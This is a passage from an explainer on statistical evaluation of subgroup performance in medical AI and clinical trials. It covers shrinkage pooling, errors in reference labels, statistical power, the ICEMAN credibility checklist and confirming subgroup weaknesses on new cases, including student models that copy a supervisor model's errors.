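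A real difference between groups may also have a harmless explanation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that a model that does as well as possible for every group will usually score differently across them, because the groups contain different mixes of cases. Sutariya and Petersen found that a skin-cancer model's accuracy differed significantly between groups, but the differences mostly followed how common cancer was in each group. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common the disease is, showed no significant differences.

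### Pooling the groups

Small groups can borrow information from the rest of the test. *Shrinkage* moves each group's score towards the average, and moves it further when the group is small:

pooled estimate = *w* × group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate

*w* = true variance between groups / (true variance + sampling variance)

Suppose a student model corrects an average of 80% of its supervisor's errors across many groups, and the true rates for those groups have a standard deviation of ten points. If it corrects two errors out of five in one group, the pooled estimate of its rate for that group is about 70%, since two out of five could easily be bad luck. If it corrects 20 out of 50, the same proportion, the estimate is about 50%.

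Herlihy and colleagues use a more detailed version that also uses data from groups that share a characteristic. For example, the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. They found this considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for small groups. *DEPART* (2026) pools language models' scores across languages and benchmarks, where many combinations have only one result.

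Pooling reduces noise but adds bias. *SureMap* (2024) notes that estimates that ignore differences between groups can do well when data are scarce, even though they are biased unless all the groups are the same. This bias can be dangerous when the errors are copied. Suppose a test contained only five of the X-rays with drains on which Student A always fails, and Student A's correction rate in other groups averaged 87%, with the same spread as before. The pooled estimate for the drain group would be about 60%.

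For many trials, Peto recommends a stronger form of pooling, in which the overall result is applied to every subgroup and the subgroups' own results get little weight. That makes sense if a drug probably works in much the same way for everyone, but it is a poor rule for a student model with a fallible supervisor, because we already know how such a student could fail completely on one kind of case. Developers should publish each group's raw counts next to any pooled estimate, and should not pool a group they have specific reasons to worry about.

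### Mistakes in the reference labels

More cases reduce the effect of chance, but not of wrong reference labels. The correction rate is especially sensitive to wrong labels because it uses only cases where the reference disagrees with the supervisor, and a wrong label can create such a disagreement.

Suppose 5% of the reference labels on the invented test are wrong at random. The supervisor was right on 800 cases, and 40 of those now look like supervisor errors. The students were also right on nearly all of them, so they seem to have copied mistakes that never happened. If the reference instead repeats the supervisor's 50 systematic errors, those cases disappear from the supervisor-error set:

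| | True correction rate | 5% of reference labels wrong at random | Reference repeats the systematic errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student A | 65% | 54% | 87% |
| Student B | 80% | 67% | 80% |

Random mistakes in the reference labels make both students look worse, but mistakes that the labels share with the supervisor make Student A look better than Student B. The problem grows as supervisors improve. If a supervisor is right 95% of the time and 5% of the reference labels are wrong at random, about half of the supervisor's apparent errors are actually right answers.

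Label quality can also differ between groups, which alone can create a gap in their scores. In the limb X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the original labels would make a perfect model seem wrong on 8% of fractures, 15% of cases with metal hardware and 40% of cases with degenerative joint disease. A developer who finds a weak group should therefore have someone recheck a random sample of labels from that group and from others before attributing the gap to the student.

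### When a small group looks safe

Peto also warns that subgroup analyses can easily miss real differences. A 1978 trial in patients who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode) suggested that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women, who made up only 179 of the 585 patients. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the FDA then approved aspirin for this purpose only in men, and did not include women until 1998. Later research did not confirm the difference.

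A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Suppose a student corrects 80% of its supervisor's errors in general but only 40% in one group. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this weakness only about a third of the time with five errors from that group, but almost always with 50.

In Adu Bonsu's study, 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic had adequate power, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. No group met all the criteria for high priority, but Adu Bonsu cautions against reading this as evidence that the models' disagreements don't matter. Researchers may also leave out the smallest groups. For example, the worst-group scores that Li and colleagues report for CAPRA cover only groups above a minimum size, so they don't show whether smaller groups are safe.

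A developer can decide what error rate would be unacceptable for a group and check whether the data rule it out, instead of testing whether the group's score differs significantly from the average. The hip-fracture network found about 28 of 29 fractures in the rarest position, which was not significantly different from its overall rate. But the Wilson interval extends down to 83%, so the result doesn't rule out a serious weakness. Showing with 95% confidence that a student's error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 cases with no errors, and showing that it is below 1% takes at least 299.

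Correcting for many tests makes real weaknesses harder to detect, so evaluators can reasonably use a lenient threshold when deciding which groups to investigate and a strict one before announcing that a group has a problem. Investigating a few false alarms is worthwhile if a missed failure could kill someone.

### Judging a claimed subgroup effect

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, turned these lessons into a checklist called ICEMAN, which has five main questions for a single trial. The last column gives a suggested equivalent of each question for a student model that may have copied its supervisor's errors.

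| Question | Most credible answer for a trial | Equivalent for copied errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | Yes, in a plan written beforehand | The developer predicted which cases the student would get wrong |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Yes, strong evidence such as a related trial | Other students of the same supervisor fail on the same kind of case |
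| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | Yes, *p* is 0.005 or less | The same threshold for the difference in correction rates |
| Did they test only a few characteristics? | Three or fewer, or they corrected for the number | The developer reports every grouping they tried |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Yes, they used the full range of values | Nobody chose the age limit that made the gap largest |

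The *p*-value counts no more than the other answers. The accompanying manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, suggests that two clearly bad answers should usually limit a claim to "low credibility", which corresponds to a 25% to 50% chance that the effect is real. The researchers acknowledge that these thresholds are arbitrary. They also don't know how well the ratings predict which effects will be confirmed, because attempts to replicate subgroup findings are extremely rare.

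One of the manual's examples shows why the number of tests matters. In a trial of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery, patients taking low-dose aspirin seemed to benefit less, but the researchers had checked more than 20 characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. A later trial randomly assigned surgical patients to low or high doses of aspirin and found that those on low doses did better.

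A more convincing case comes from a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in injured patients. The drug lowered the risk of bleeding to death by 32% when given within an hour of injury and by 21% when given between one and three hours, but raised it by 44% when given later. The researchers had chosen the three time periods in advance, and the interaction test gave a *p*-value below 0.0001. The manual still rates this claim as only moderately credible, partly because there was little earlier evidence for it.

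Planning an analysis helps only if researchers are specific and keep to the plan. In *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 356 plans for studies that combine patients' records from several trials. Of these, 94% included subgroup analyses, but only 4% of those included a prediction of the direction of any difference. They also found published results for 166 of the plans. Only 32 of these reports matched their plan, and 95 left out at least one planned analysis.

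### Confirming a discovery on new cases

Developers can't plan for every weakness, and a search may find one nobody would have predicted, as the radiologist's did with chest drains. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. A hypothesis that comes from one set of data can't be tested fairly on the same data.

A developer can use new cases to check a subgroup result that came from a search. The developer first writes down exactly which cases belong to the suspect group, then collects reference labels for new cases that fit the description and scores the student on them. This is a single planned test, so it needs no correction for the number of groups searched.

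In the earlier example with 20 equally good groups, the worst scored about 83% by bad luck. On new cases of the same kind, the student would average 91%, and the group would no longer look weak. If the group's true accuracy were 83%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 100 new cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 91%. The developer can limit collection to cases from that group, so this may be practical even if the group is rare.

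Bissoto and colleagues followed this approach in their study of enlarged hearts. They found 15 hidden groups in one set of X-rays, then measured the network's performance on another. After a Bonferroni correction, accuracy in 11 of the 15 hidden groups still differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images, as did accuracy in eight of the 17 groups based on recorded characteristics. Chance in the first set of images therefore can't explain these differences. Some individual figures are still imprecise. For example, the 10% detection rate in the group associated with heavy men has a margin of error of about ten points.

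All of these images came from the same collection, so the results may not hold at another hospital. Adu Bonsu's measure of vulnerability ranged from 0.03 to 0.39 across 145 hospitals. Part of that spread is chance, because some hospitals contributed only about 50 patients. Even so, a hospital that plans to use a model should repeat the important subgroup tests on its own patients.
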